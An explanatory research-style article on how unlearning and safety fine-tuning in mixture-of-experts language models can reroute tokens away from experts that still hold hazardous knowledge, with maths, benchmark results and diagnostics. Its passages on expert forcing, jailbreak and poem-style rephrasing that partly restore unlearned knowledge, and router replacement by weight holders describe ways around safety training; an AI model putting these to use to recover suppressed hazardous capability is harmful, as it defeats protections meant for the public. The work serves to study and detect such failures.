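# Router shortcuts in mixture-of-experts models: how training can reroute inputs instead of changing experts, and how to detect it

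## How a mixture-of-experts model chooses which parameters to use

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a neural network that uses only some of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, on each input. Most large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that take in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. An ordinary, or "dense", transformer uses every parameter in these layers to process every token. In an MoE model, a layer instead has many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token.

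Developers use this design because it lets a model have more parameters without using more computation per token. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, trained a dense model and an MoE model that both use 1.3 billion parameters per token, though the MoE model has 6.9 billion in total. The MoE model matched the dense model's performance with about a third of the training tokens and in about half the time. But the design also makes it harder to train a behaviour out of a model, because training can change which experts an input reaches while leaving the experts themselves mostly unchanged.

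### From one feed-forward network to many

A transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then works on each token separately. The feed-forward network receives a hidden state x, which is the list of numbers that represents the token at that depth. In its simplest version, which appears in *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026), it computes

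FFN(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · x)

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of parameters and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Many newer models use three matrices instead of two, in the form W_down(W_up x ⊙ Act(W_gate x)), as in *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2024). Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and Act is a simple nonlinear function. In either case the layer adds the result to x and passes the sum upward, so every later layer receives an input that depends on what this one computed.

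An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward network with E feed-forward networks, called experts. The experts, f₁ to f_E, have the same structure but different parameters. The router is usually a single matrix, Θ, with one row per expert. Multiplying the hidden state x by this matrix gives one score per expert, s = Θx. An expert scores highly when x points in a similar direction to that expert's row.

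The layer then keeps the k experts with the highest scores and skips the rest, a rule known as top-k routing. A softmax function turns the scores of the chosen experts into positive weights that add up to one: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, a paper on removing knowledge from MoE models, give the output as

y = Σ_{j ∈ S(x)} w_j · f_j(x), with w_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_{m ∈ S(x)} exp(s_m)

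where S(x) is the set of selected experts.

A router is much smaller than the experts it chooses between. In Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B, hidden states have 4,096 entries and each layer has eight experts, so each layer's router has 32,768 parameters. A single expert has about 176 million, calculated from the dimensions listed in *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024).

The model selects experts separately for each token in each MoE layer. A token's route is the set of experts selected for it across all layers. OLMoE has 16 layers and selects eight experts in each, so each token passes through 128 experts.

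### A toy layer with four experts

Suppose a layer has four experts, the router gives them scores of 2.0, 1.5, 1.2 and 0.3 for some token, and k is 2. Only experts 1 and 2 run, because they have the two highest scores. Since e^2.0 is about 7.39 and e^1.5 about 4.48, their weights are 7.39/11.87 ≈ 0.62 and 4.48/11.87 ≈ 0.38. The layer's output is 0.62 · f₁(x) + 0.38 · f₂(x).

Expert 1 scores 0.8 higher than expert 3, the highest-scoring unselected expert. If the other scores don't change, expert 1 drops out only if its score falls by more than 0.8. Expert 2 leads expert 3 by only 0.3. This smaller gap is expert 3's selection margin, the gap that must close before it replaces a selected expert. Expert 4's selection margin is 1.2.

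Score changes within the margins adjust the weights smoothly without changing which experts are selected. When a change exceeds a margin, the selection changes abruptly. For example, if expert 3's score rises to 1.51, it replaces expert 2 and immediately takes over expert 2's whole share of about 0.38.

Models differ in when they apply the softmax. Mixtral applies it to the selected scores only, as above. Muennighoff and colleagues apply it to all the experts' scores first and then keep the top k. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, works the same way. In the toy layer this second method gives probabilities of 0.45, 0.27, 0.20 and 0.08. The layer keeps the first two as they are, so the weights add up to 0.72 rather than 1. (Dividing both by 0.72 would bring back 0.62 and 0.38.)

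Both methods select the same experts, because softmax never changes the order of the scores. They differ in whether the scores of unselected experts affect the output. Suppose expert 3 rises from 1.2 to 1.4, which is still too low for selection. The output stays the same with softmax over the selected experts, but with softmax over all experts, the weights of experts 1 and 2 fall to 0.43 and 0.26, even though expert 3 does not run. Some recent models don't use softmax. The experiments in *Function Over Form* (2026), for example, use a sigmoid, a function that converts each score independently of the others. The toy layer will keep using softmax over the selected experts.

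### Shared experts and load balancing

Some models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's scores. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, proposed using them to hold knowledge that all tokens need, so that the routed experts would not each have to learn it. It is unclear whether they help. When Muennighoff and colleagues turned one of 32 routed experts into a shared one, performance got slightly worse, and they point out that the change cuts the possible combinations of experts in a layer from 35,960 to 4,495. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports no measurable gain in quality and slower inference. Shared experts do limit rerouting, because no change to the router can steer a token away from them.

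Routers also need some mechanism to spread tokens across experts. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained without one, the first layer initially sent every token to a single expert. A second expert later received some of the tokens, and the others stayed almost unused. The usual remedy is an extra load-balancing loss, E · Σ f_i P_i, where E is the number of experts, f_i is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and P_i is the average probability that the router gives it. The loss is high when the same few experts get most of the tokens and most of the probability. An alternative, which DeepSeek-V3 popularized, adds an adjustable bias to each expert's score and needs no extra loss.

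Load balancing acts on averages over many tokens, so it does not protect against rerouting. If one kind of input moves from expert 1 to expert 3 and another kind moves the opposite way, the averages can stay the same.

Evidence on how far experts specialise differs by model. Jiang and colleagues found that Mixtral selects experts in very similar proportions for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy texts. Its choices seemed to depend more on syntax than on topic. For example, indentation in code tended to go to the same experts. Muennighoff and colleagues, however, found experts in OLMoE that specialise by domain and vocabulary. Rerouting can change a behaviour only if the experts differ in ways that affect it, so results from one of these models may not apply to the other.

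### The models that recur

Researchers have studied rerouting mostly in models of modest size with public weights. The table gives the sizes of five of them in billions of parameters.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Routed experts per MoE layer | Selected per token | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 14.3 | 2.7 | 60 | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 15.7 | 2.4 | 64 | 6 | 2 |
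| OLMoE | 6.9 | 1.3 | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 | 3.3 | 128 | 8 | 0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47 | 13 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

The Qwen1.5-MoE figures come from its developer, Alibaba's Qwen team. The Qwen3-30B-A3B figures come from Qwen's model card and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The DeepSeek-V2-Lite figures are second-hand, from *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2025). The OLMoE figures come from Muennighoff and colleagues, and the Mixtral figures from Jiang and colleagues.

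Much larger open-weight models use the same principle. DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. That is about one in eighteen, compared with more than one in four for Mixtral. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes how DeepSeek-V3's router selects 8 of 256 experts, which run alongside shared ones.

### Unlearning and safety fine-tuning

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data or knowledge from a trained model without training it again from scratch. The forget set holds examples of what should go. The retain set holds data on which performance should stay the same. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SEUF*, the first study devoted to unlearning in MoE language models, write the general problem as

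minimise ℓ_f(θ; D_f) + λ · ℓ_r(θ; D_r)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and D_f and D_r are the forget and retain sets. The forget loss ℓ_f is low when the model does badly on the forget set, in whatever sense the method defines. The retain loss ℓ_r is low when the model still does well on the retain set, and λ sets how much that counts. Four methods come up repeatedly:

- **Gradient ascent** runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set: it changes the parameters so that the model predicts those texts less well. In its plain form it has no retain loss, and it can wreck a model if it runs for too long.
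- **Gradient difference** combines gradient ascent on the forget set with normal training on the retain set.
- **Negative preference optimization (NPO)** treats texts in the forget set as rejected answers and makes them less likely than they were under the original model. The push weakens as they become unlikely, which makes NPO gentler than gradient ascent.
- **Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)** works on hidden states inside the model. It drives those for forget-set inputs towards a random direction and holds those for retain-set inputs close to their original values.

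Safety fine-tuning instead aims to make the model refuse harmful requests or answer them safely, whether or not it still has the relevant knowledge. Developers generally use the same methods that turn a pretrained model into a chat assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers, which are often refusals when the request is harmful. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Mixtral and OLMoE both went through these two stages to become general assistants.

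In their standard form, none of these objectives specifies which experts the model should use. The losses depend on the model's outputs or, for RMU, on its hidden states, and any parameter change that lowers the loss counts as an improvement.

### What the benchmarks measure

The most important test for unlearning in MoE models is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). It asks multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and successful unlearning should lower the score. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is also multiple-choice but covers 57 school, university and professional subjects. Researchers use it to check that a model has kept its general abilities, so a high score is good.

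Each question in both tests has four options, so a model that guesses at random scores 0.25 on average, which is therefore the floor for unlearning on WMDP. A score well below 0.25 would not mean more thorough forgetting, because a model needs some information about the right answer to avoid it consistently.

Scores can fall only as far as the floor of 0.25, so small differences matter more than they appear to. Zhuang and colleagues measured WMDP accuracies of 0.42 for Qwen1.5-MoE and 0.38 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite before any unlearning. Complete success would therefore lower the scores by only 0.17 and 0.13, and a difference of a few hundredths between two methods is a sizeable part of that drop. The same applies to MMLU, where the two models started at about 0.60 and 0.55. A model that drops from 0.60 to 0.30 has lost nearly all of the ability that the test can detect, although its score has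 only halved.

RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning) tests whether a model has forgotten details about well-known people. The model must write its answers rather than choose among four options, so guessing would score close to zero. Several methods in Zhuang and colleagues' experiments lowered the score to that level.

MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation) tests the unlearning of copyrighted text, such as books and news articles. It measures, among other things, whether the model can still recite the text or answer questions about it, whether an outsider could tell that the text was in the training data, and how well the model performs on other material. Zhu and colleagues use MUSE alongside WMDP. Zhuang and colleagues left it out because it requires first fine-tuning the model on the text it will later unlearn. They argue that MoE models can be unstable during fine-tuning, which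 would make it hard to separate the effects of unlearning from those of fine-tuning.

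## What counts as a router shortcut

A router shortcut lowers the training loss by sending inputs to other experts, while the experts that used to process them keep the behaviour that the training should have removed. A trained model contains a router shortcut if three things are true:

- For the inputs that the training targets, the model selects different experts than before.
- The behaviour changed because the selection changed.
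- The bypassed experts still produce the old behaviour when the model uses them.

A change in which experts are selected can count as a router shortcut even if the router's parameters stay the same. Zhuang and colleagues found that selections shift even when the router is frozen, because updates to earlier layers change the hidden states it receives.

The toy layer shows why all three conditions matter. It runs experts 1 and 2, with weights of 0.62 and 0.38. Suppose the token belongs to a hazardous question and only expert 2 holds the answer. Before weighting, expert 2 adds 10 points to the score of the right option, so the layer contributes about 3.8 points. The table lists four changes training might make and the effect of then restoring the original selection.

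| Effect of training | Experts that run | Points for the right option | Points with the original selection | Router shortcut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 3 replaces expert 2 | 1 and 3 | 0 | 3.8 | Yes |
| Expert 2 loses the answer | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Expert 3 replaces expert 2, which also loses the answer | 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Expert 3 replaces expert 2 but learns the same answer | 1 and 3 | 3.8 | 3.8 | No |

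Expert 3 replaces expert 2 in three of these cases, but only one of the three is a shortcut. Comparing the selected experts before and after training would give the same result for each. An expert selection shift therefore satisfies the first condition but doesn't show whether the other two are met.

This limits what some of the early evidence can show. Zhuang and colleagues tracked which experts processed the forget set during gradient ascent. The overlap with the original model's expert selection fell steadily, as did the forget loss, and they concluded that the result was "fake unlearning". But both curves could look the same even if the bypassed experts had lost the knowledge.

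In another experiment, which comes closer, they applied gradient ascent to the routers alone. WMDP accuracy fell to about chance, 0.25 in Qwen1.5-MoE and 0.24 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Since no other parameters changed, the experts lost nothing, and restoring the old routers would recover the original model exactly. However, MMLU accuracy also fell, to 0.30 and 0.33. Changing the routers alone can evidently cut off knowledge, but here it also cut off much of the models' general ability.

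### Other changes in routing

Almost any training will change some selections, since tokens with small selection margins can switch experts even after a small update. These switches are harmless if the new expert does much the same as the old one, or if the old one had little effect on the behaviour in question.

For example, in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained OLMoE to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts reworded to get past a model's refusals. Their method, RASA, aims to repair safety-critical experts, the ones that run more often on harmful prompts the model answers than on matched prompts it refuses. After training, these experts ran about 5 to 7% less often on jailbreak prompts, a small shift in routing. Little of the improvement depended on this shift, since the share of harmless responses fell only from 1.00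 to between 0.94 and 0.96 when the researchers forced the model back onto its original routes.

Router collapse, in which the router sends nearly all tokens to the same few experts, is a different problem, and load balancing normally prevents it. Collapse affects every kind of input and leaves most experts unused, whereas a shortcut can affect the forget set alone without changing how much each expert is used. A model with a collapsed router may also meet all three conditions for a shortcut if the router no longer reaches the experts that hold some hazardous knowledge, but its general performance will probably suffer too.

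A shortcut is harder to distinguish from a case where already-safe experts come to dominate the output. Suppose training raises expert 1's score in the toy layer from 2.0 to 5.0. Experts 1 and 2 still run, but expert 2's weight drops from 0.38 to 0.03 and its contribution from 3.8 points to 0.3. This isn't a router shortcut under the definition used here, because the router still selects the same experts. But expert 2 is as intact as it would be after a shortcut. An expert can also come to dominate without any change in the router, if its own output grows.

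Liang and colleagues use the term "alignment shortcut" for both rerouting and dominance. The distinction matters because a test that checks only which experts run can't detect dominance, and forcing the original selection would not reverse it. The router-only experiment above may have involved both, since a router selects experts and also weights their outputs.

### Hiding knowledge in dense models

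Unlearning can also hide knowledge in dense models, which have no router. Researchers usually test for this by relearning, in which they briefly fine-tune the unlearned model and check whether it regains knowledge that the new training data can't have taught it.

In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied unlearning methods to two dense three-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5, until the models answered none of the forget-set questions about celebrities correctly. They then retrained each model on 10% of those questions and tested it on the rest. The Llama model had scored 92% before unlearning. After retraining, it scored 68% when the unlearning method was gradient ascent, 53% for RMU, 48% for gradient difference and 18% for NPO.

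Yang and colleagues put the score for guessing at 33%. A model that had been scoring below that level could rise to it by answering at random, without recovering any knowledge. The results for gradient ascent, RMU and gradient difference are well above 33%, but the result for NPO is not. In a second test, Yang and colleagues retrained the models on 1,000 unrelated instructions. The Llama model scored between 14 and 33%, no better than guessing, which is weak evidence of recovery. The Qwen model reached 64% after gradient ascent, which is much stronger evidence.

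To find the cause, Yang and colleagues multiplied each neuron's value, in attention as well as in the feed-forward networks, by the gradient of the right answer's probability. This estimates how much the neuron raises or lowers that probability. Erasing a fact should weaken the neurons that raise that probability. In most cases, however, unlearning did more to strengthen neurons that lower it, which they call "spurious unlearning neurons". When they added a penalty on this suppression to gradient difference, the Llama model's score after retraining fell from 48% to 15%. Penalizing the suppression made the knowledge harder to recover, which supports their explanation.

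Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found that a model can keep its knowledge even when it seems ruined. They used gradient ascent to make Yi-6B, a dense model, unlearn paper abstracts and computer code in a hundred successive requests. Accuracy fell from 78.9% to 9.1% on the forget set and from 65.5% to 6.2% on the retain set. Brief fine-tuning on the forget set brought the scores back to 80.0% and 65.0%. The retain-set recovery is the better evidence that knowledge survived, because the fine-tuning data did not include that material, while the forget-set recovery proves little because the model was retrained on the same texts.

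Some forgetting did last. With a learning rate six times as high, accuracy on both sets fell to about zero and relearning raised it only to around 2%, so the model had lost its general abilities too. A more selective method, which updates only the most influential parameters, lowered forget-set accuracy to 27.8% and kept retain-set accuracy above 50%. Retraining on unrelated data then raised forget-set accuracy only to 31.5%. Xu and colleagues call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", a reasonable hedge because in this test they did not let the model relearn from the forget set.

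A router shortcut can be easier to undo than this kind of suppression. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token, so other parts of the network have to counteract any remaining knowledge, and undoing that may take more training. Xu and colleagues report that jailbreak prompts, worked examples and lower numerical precision all failed to restore models whose performance had collapsed, even when relearning restored them. After a router shortcut, the knowledge remains in experts that don't run, and selecting them again may be enough to recover it. When Zhu and colleagues forced an unlearned MoE model to use its original experts, its accuracy on rerouted forget-set questions rose from 0.26 to 0.37 without any further training.

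MoE models can also hide knowledge the way dense models do, because training can create suppressing neurons in their attention and expert parameters. A model without a router shortcut may therefore still relearn the hidden knowledge quickly.

### Hard cases

The toy layer puts the answer in a single expert, but real models may spread a fact over several. Bypassing one of them might then change nothing, and restoring one might not bring the behaviour back, so it makes more sense to judge the bypassed experts together. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that this matters in practice. They ran unlearning twice with routing held nearly constant, changing only the most relevant expert in the first run and all of them in the second. Forcing the model to use the original experts afterwards raised accuracy by 7 percentage points in the first run and by 3 in the second. Changing a single expert seems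 to have left some of the knowledge in the others.

Training can also bypass an expert and partly change it. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned all of OLMoE's parameters for safety, which raised the share of harmless responses to jailbreaks from 0.10–0.47, depending on the attack, to almost 1.00. When the trained model used the original routes, the share fell to 0.54–0.61. This was still above the original model's share, so rerouting seems to explain only part of the improvement, and other changes the rest. The definition therefore has to allow for partial shortcuts like this one.

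If a developer later deletes the bypassed expert, the model no longer contains a shortcut, unless another bypassed expert holds the same knowledge. The behaviour first disappeared through rerouting, but no router can select an expert that no longer exists. Deletion would probably also make the model worse on other inputs that the expert served. Removing only the expert's row from the router would not be enough, since anyone with the weights could add a new row.

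Rerouting can't bypass knowledge stored in attention or shared experts, because these run whatever the router does. If such knowledge no longer affects the output, training may have changed those parts directly, which would not be a router shortcut. But the model may also have needed certain routed experts to turn the knowledge into an answer. If the router has stopped selecting those experts, and selecting them again would restore the answer, this counts as a router shortcut even though the knowledge was never stored in them.

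It is also hard to remove knowledge from shared experts. Zhuang and colleagues lowered DeepSeek-V2-Lite's WMDP accuracy to about 0.25 by changing one routed expert, which left general performance at 0.51. When they changed the shared experts as well, general performance fell to 0.36 at the same level of forgetting.

Finally, a developer may switch an expert off on purpose. Liang and colleagues describe SteerMoE, which does this without changing the experts. While the model runs, it lowers the router scores of experts linked to unsafe responses. This is not a shortcut as defined here, because no training objective rewarded rerouting instead of repair, and the developer knows that the experts are intact. But anyone who can edit the model can undo it as easily as a shortcut. In Liang and colleagues' tests on OLMoE, it raised the share of harmless responses by only 0.03 for each of three attacks.

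### The router is also a parameter

A reasonable objection is that the router consists of parameters, just like the experts, so if training changes the model's behavior by changing the router, that change should count as no less real than a change to an expert.

Zhu and colleagues concede that new routes are not in themselves a sign of failure. Unlearning aims for a model that behaves as if it had never seen the forget set. Because the forget set helped shape the original router, there is no reason to expect such a model to choose the same experts, and even a perfect result might include some new routes.

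Whether a shortcut is a failure depends on what the developer wants. If the goal is for the deployed model to stop behaving in a certain way, and the developer runs it on its own servers, rerouting may be good enough because users can't choose the experts. Zhu and colleagues describe expert forcing, their test of making an unlearned model use its original experts, as a "worst-case diagnostic", not as a threat to deployed models.

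Even then, the change has to hold for prompts that differ from the training data. Zhu and colleagues tested this on WMDP's cybersecurity questions by changing only the prompt. Adding five example questions raised the unlearned model's accuracy from 0.26 to 0.38, and rephrasing the question as a poem raised it to 0.37. After unlearning with their own method, which keeps routing nearly constant, the same changes raised accuracy only from 0.24 to 0.28 and 0.29, respectively. These results fit the idea that unfamiliar prompts can get around a shortcut, but Zhu and colleagues did not report whether the successful prompts had reached the bypassed experts.

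The other goal is that the capability should be absent from weights that other people can modify. A router shortcut does not achieve this, because anyone who has the weights can replace the routers or override their choices, and the experts will run as before. The routers in Qwen3-30B-A3B total only about 12.6 million parameters, or 0.04% of the model, and Zhu and colleagues calculate that a copy takes up about 25 MB.

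An attacker would still need to know which experts to select. Zhu and colleagues took the selections from the original model, but an attacker who has that model has no reason to attack the unlearned one. The risk is greatest when a developer keeps the original private and releases only the unlearned version. Attackers would then have to search for the bypassed experts or fine-tune the model until it used them again, and the forcing test does not measure how hard either would be.

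## Why training changes the route, even when the router is frozen

The losses used in unlearning and safety fine-tuning normally contain no term for the route, yet training on them changes which experts run. An expert's score is the dot product of its router row and the token's hidden state, so changing either can change the score. When the router is trainable, its gradient tends to lower the score of whichever selected expert contributes most to the unwanted behaviour. When the router is frozen, updates to earlier layers can still change the route by changing the hidden state.

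### The gradient on a router row

Let L be the ordinary prediction loss on a text from the forget set, which is low when the model predicts the text well. The vector ∂L/∂y describes how fast L changes with each entry of the layer's output y. To find how L depends on the score of expert j, start with the weights. Under softmax over the selected experts, a higher score s_j raises expert j's weight and lowers the others:

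∂w_i/∂s_j = w_i (1[i = j] − w_j)

Here 1[i = j] is 1 for expert j itself and 0 for the others. Multiplying each change by the corresponding expert's output and adding up gives the change in the layer's output:

∂y/∂s_j = w_j (f_j − y)

A higher score therefore moves the output away from the current mixture, y, and towards expert j's own output, f_j. Since s_j = Θ_j x, the chain rule gives the gradient on expert j's router row:

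∂L/∂Θ_j = w_j ⟨∂L/∂y, f_j − y⟩ xᵀ

The angle brackets denote multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. For an unselected expert the gradient is zero, because neither its output nor its score enters y. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same gradient for the score, including the zero.

The bracket is negative if moving the output towards f_j would make the forget text easier to predict. In that case, ordinary training would raise expert j's score because it lowers L, while gradient ascent lowers the score because it raises L. Under gradient ascent, the score falls fastest for the expert with the largest product of weight and helpfulness. The score gradients of the selected experts add up to zero, so whenever one score falls, at least one other rises.

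The formula holds for any loss, because it depends on the loss only through ∂L/∂y. Supervised fine-tuning on refusals raises the scores of selected experts that make the refusal more likely than the current mixture does. At the layer where its loss applies, RMU raises the scores of selected experts whose outputs move the hidden state towards the random target.

*ProbMoE* (2026) explains that standard training computes gradients only through the weights of the selected experts and ignores the jump that occurs when one expert replaces another. Training therefore doesn't compare one route with another, but it can still cause a jump, because lowering an expert's score reduces its weight and can also remove it from the selection.

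### How the expert with the answer drops out

In the toy layer, only expert 2 holds the hazardous answer, which is worth 10 points before weighting and 3.8 after. Suppose training lowers the 3.8 by updating only the router, and that this token alone determines the updates.

Raising expert 2's score adds 0.38 · (10 − 3.8) ≈ 2.4 points per unit, and raising expert 1's score removes 0.62 · 3.8 ≈ 2.4 points per unit. Training therefore lowers expert 2's score and raises expert 1's by the same amount. The table uses a learning rate that moves each score by 0.1 in the first step.

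| Steps | Expert 1's score | Expert 2's score | Experts that run | Expert 2's weight | Points for the right option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1 and 2 | 0.38 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 2.10 | 1.40 | 1 and 2 | 0.33 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 2.19 | 1.31 | 1 and 2 | 0.29 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 2.28 | 1.22 | 1 and 2 | 0.26 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 2.36 | 1.14 | 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 |

Expert 3's score stays at 1.2. The router selects expert 3 in the fourth step only because expert 2's score has fallen below 1.2. The points then drop from 2.6 to 0, although no gradient reflected what expert 3 would contribute.

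The same thing would happen more slowly if expert 1 held the answer. Expert 1 starts with a lead of 0.8 over expert 3, and at the same learning rate it would drop out in the ninth step. A larger lead allows more training steps to change the expert before it drops out.

### Other ways to compute the weights

If the layer selects only one expert, softmax over the selected experts gives it a weight of 1, whatever its score. The output y then equals f_j, and the gradient through the router is zero. Both *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (2024) and *Scaling Fine-Grained MoE Beyond 50B Parameters* (2025) point this out, and the second applies softmax to all experts in its one-expert model to keep a gradient in the router.

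Softmax over all experts also gives the scores of unselected experts a gradient, because those scores affect every weight. The table gives the gradient on the score for three common designs, where d stands for ∂L/∂y.

| Weights | Selected expert | Unselected expert | Gradient when k = 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax over the selected experts | w_j ⟨d, f_j − y⟩ | 0 | No |
| Softmax over all experts | w_j ⟨d, f_j − y⟩ | −w_j ⟨d, y⟩ | Yes |
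| Sigmoid of each score | w_j (1 − w_j) ⟨d, f_j⟩ | 0 | Yes |

For an unselected expert in the second row, w_j is the probability that softmax assigns to it, even though the expert doesn't run. The gradient for its score contains no f_j, so it doesn't depend on what that expert would have contributed. If the layer's output as a whole helps predict the forget text, gradient ascent raises the scores of all unselected experts.

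In the toy layer, expert 2 drops out slightly sooner when the softmax covers all experts. Its score initially falls at a rate of 2.0 while expert 3's rises at 0.5, so the gap between them closes at 2.5. When the softmax covers only the selected experts, the gap closes at 2.4.

Some models rescale the selected experts' weights to add up to 1. *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) includes this option in its general description of these layers. When the weights come from a softmax over all experts, rescaling cancels the unselected experts' scores. *Improving Routing in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Graph of Tokens* (2025) proves that the result equals a softmax over only the selected experts, so the gradient in the table's first row applies.

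### How deselection protects an expert

Training would normally change expert 2 as well as the router. The gradient on an expert's parameters is multiplied by the expert's weight, so it shrinks as the weight falls. In the toy layer, expert 2's weight drops from 0.38 to 0.26 over the first three steps, which by itself reduces the gradient on its parameters by about a third. When expert 2 drops out, the gradient from this token falls to zero, so further training on the token can't change whatever part of the answer the expert still holds.

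Expert 2's router row also stops receiving a gradient from the token, so the task loss no longer directly changes its score. Expert 2 could return if expert 3's score fell or the hidden state changed. But in the simplified toy layer, the loss drives no further changes because the points are already at zero.

In a real model, gradient ascent would continue, because the forget text can always become less likely. The gradient would then reach the replacement experts, which may contain no knowledge of the topic. Zhuang and colleagues argue that damage to such experts explains much of the loss of general ability in unlearned MoE models.

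An expert rarely loses all its tokens at once, so the protection applies token by token. Forget-set tokens with larger margins may still reach expert 2 and continue to change it, while training on retain-set tokens favors keeping its other abilities. How much knowledge survives depends on how quickly the router sends the relevant tokens elsewhere. Forget-set tokens are often concentrated in a few experts. For WMDP text in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Zhuang and colleagues found that about six to nine of the 64 experts in a layer processed most of the tokens. If the router stops selecting those experts early in training, much of the knowledge could remain intact.

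Most developers train with AdamW, an optimizer that keeps a running average of past gradients and also shrinks all parameters slightly at each step. Both features can change parameters whose current gradient is zero, as Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) note in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*. The settings in Zhu and colleagues' unlearning experiments suggest that the effect is small. If an expert's gradients had been steady and then stopped, the running average would move its parameters about as far as nine more steps would have. The shrinkage would total about 0.3% over the maximum of 10,000 steps, assuming a constant learning rate. The running average also continues to lower the router row for a few steps, which makes the expert less likely to be selected again.

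If training includes a load-balancing loss, that loss can also move the router rows of unselected experts. Yoon and colleagues show that its gradient depends on how often the model uses each expert and on the router's probabilities, but not on the experts' outputs. The loss may bring an underused expert back into use, but it can't distinguish an expert that holds hazardous knowledge from one that doesn't. The unlearning losses that Zhu and colleagues list don't include a load-balancing term.

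Some training methods deliberately send gradients to unselected experts' router rows. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) describes a straight-through estimator, which selects experts as usual but computes gradients as if no selection had taken place, so a deselected expert's score can keep changing. The expert still doesn't run, so training doesn't change its own knowledge unless its score rises enough for the router to select it again.

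### Is the router easier to change than the experts?

The gradient shows that training can reroute tokens, but not that it will do so before it changes the experts. Zhu and colleagues claim that it will, calling the router "the cheaper descent direction". They give two reasons: a single linear map controls every expert in the layer, and the gradients they observed had larger norms (total lengths) for the router than for the experts.

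The gradient norms are weak evidence because Zhu and colleagues trained with AdamW. For each parameter, AdamW divides the running average of its gradients by the square root of the running average of their squares. Multiplying all of a parameter's gradients by 100 would produce larger steps under plain gradient descent, but would leave AdamW's steps almost unchanged unless the gradients were close to 10⁻⁸, the constant AdamW adds to the denominator. With AdamW, both router and expert parameters typically move by no more than about the learning rate per step.

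The other reason, which applies whatever the gradient size, is that a router row affects the layer only through the expert's score, and a small change in that score can remove the expert's whole contribution. Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ in a model whose hidden states have 2,048 entries. If those entries have an average size of 1, and every entry of a router row moves by the learning rate in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by about 0.06 per step. A margin of 0.3, like expert 2's in the toy layer, would close in about five steps. This is close to a best case for rerouting, since a real update combines many tokens that push the row in different directions.

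But an expert can change quickly too. Each of its neurons also multiplies a row of parameters by x, so the same learning rate can shift each neuron's input by a similar amount. An expert has hundreds or thousands of these neurons, which change at once. Leverage makes the shortcut plausible, but it doesn't establish that the router lowers the loss faster than the experts do. A test would apply the router's part of an update and the experts' part separately, then compare their effects on the loss.

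### Training only the router

Zhuang and colleagues come closest to such a comparison. Besides their router-only experiment, they ran gradient ascent on the experts alone and on the router and experts together.

| Parameters trained | Qwen1.5-MoE: WMDP | Qwen1.5-MoE: MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: WMDP | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
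| Routers only | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Experts only | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Routers and experts | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

Training only the routers lowered WMDP accuracy as much as training only the experts, even though routers have far fewer parameters. This supports the idea that routers have a large effect for their size. It doesn't show that training changes routers more easily than experts, because the final scores don't measure how quickly each run reached them. In Qwen1.5-MoE, training routers and experts together lowered WMDP accuracy less than training either alone. The joint run could in principle have changed only the routers, so its higher accuracy must be due to how the training went, not a limit on what it could reach.

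All six runs also brought MMLU scores close to chance, since gradient ascent has no retain loss to penalize this damage. When a model has lost most of its measurable abilities, similar WMDP scores are weak evidence that the same kind of change produced them.

Yoon and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that changing only the router can change a model's behaviour, although they were trying to improve models rather than remove anything from them. They updated only the last layer's router, on the order of 0.001% of the parameters, in Qwen3-30B-A3B and in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They trained each router on about 2,200 correct solutions to mathematics problems. For each token that the model found hard to predict, they sampled alternative sets of experts, measured the loss under each, and trained the router to favour the best set if its loss was lower than the current set's.

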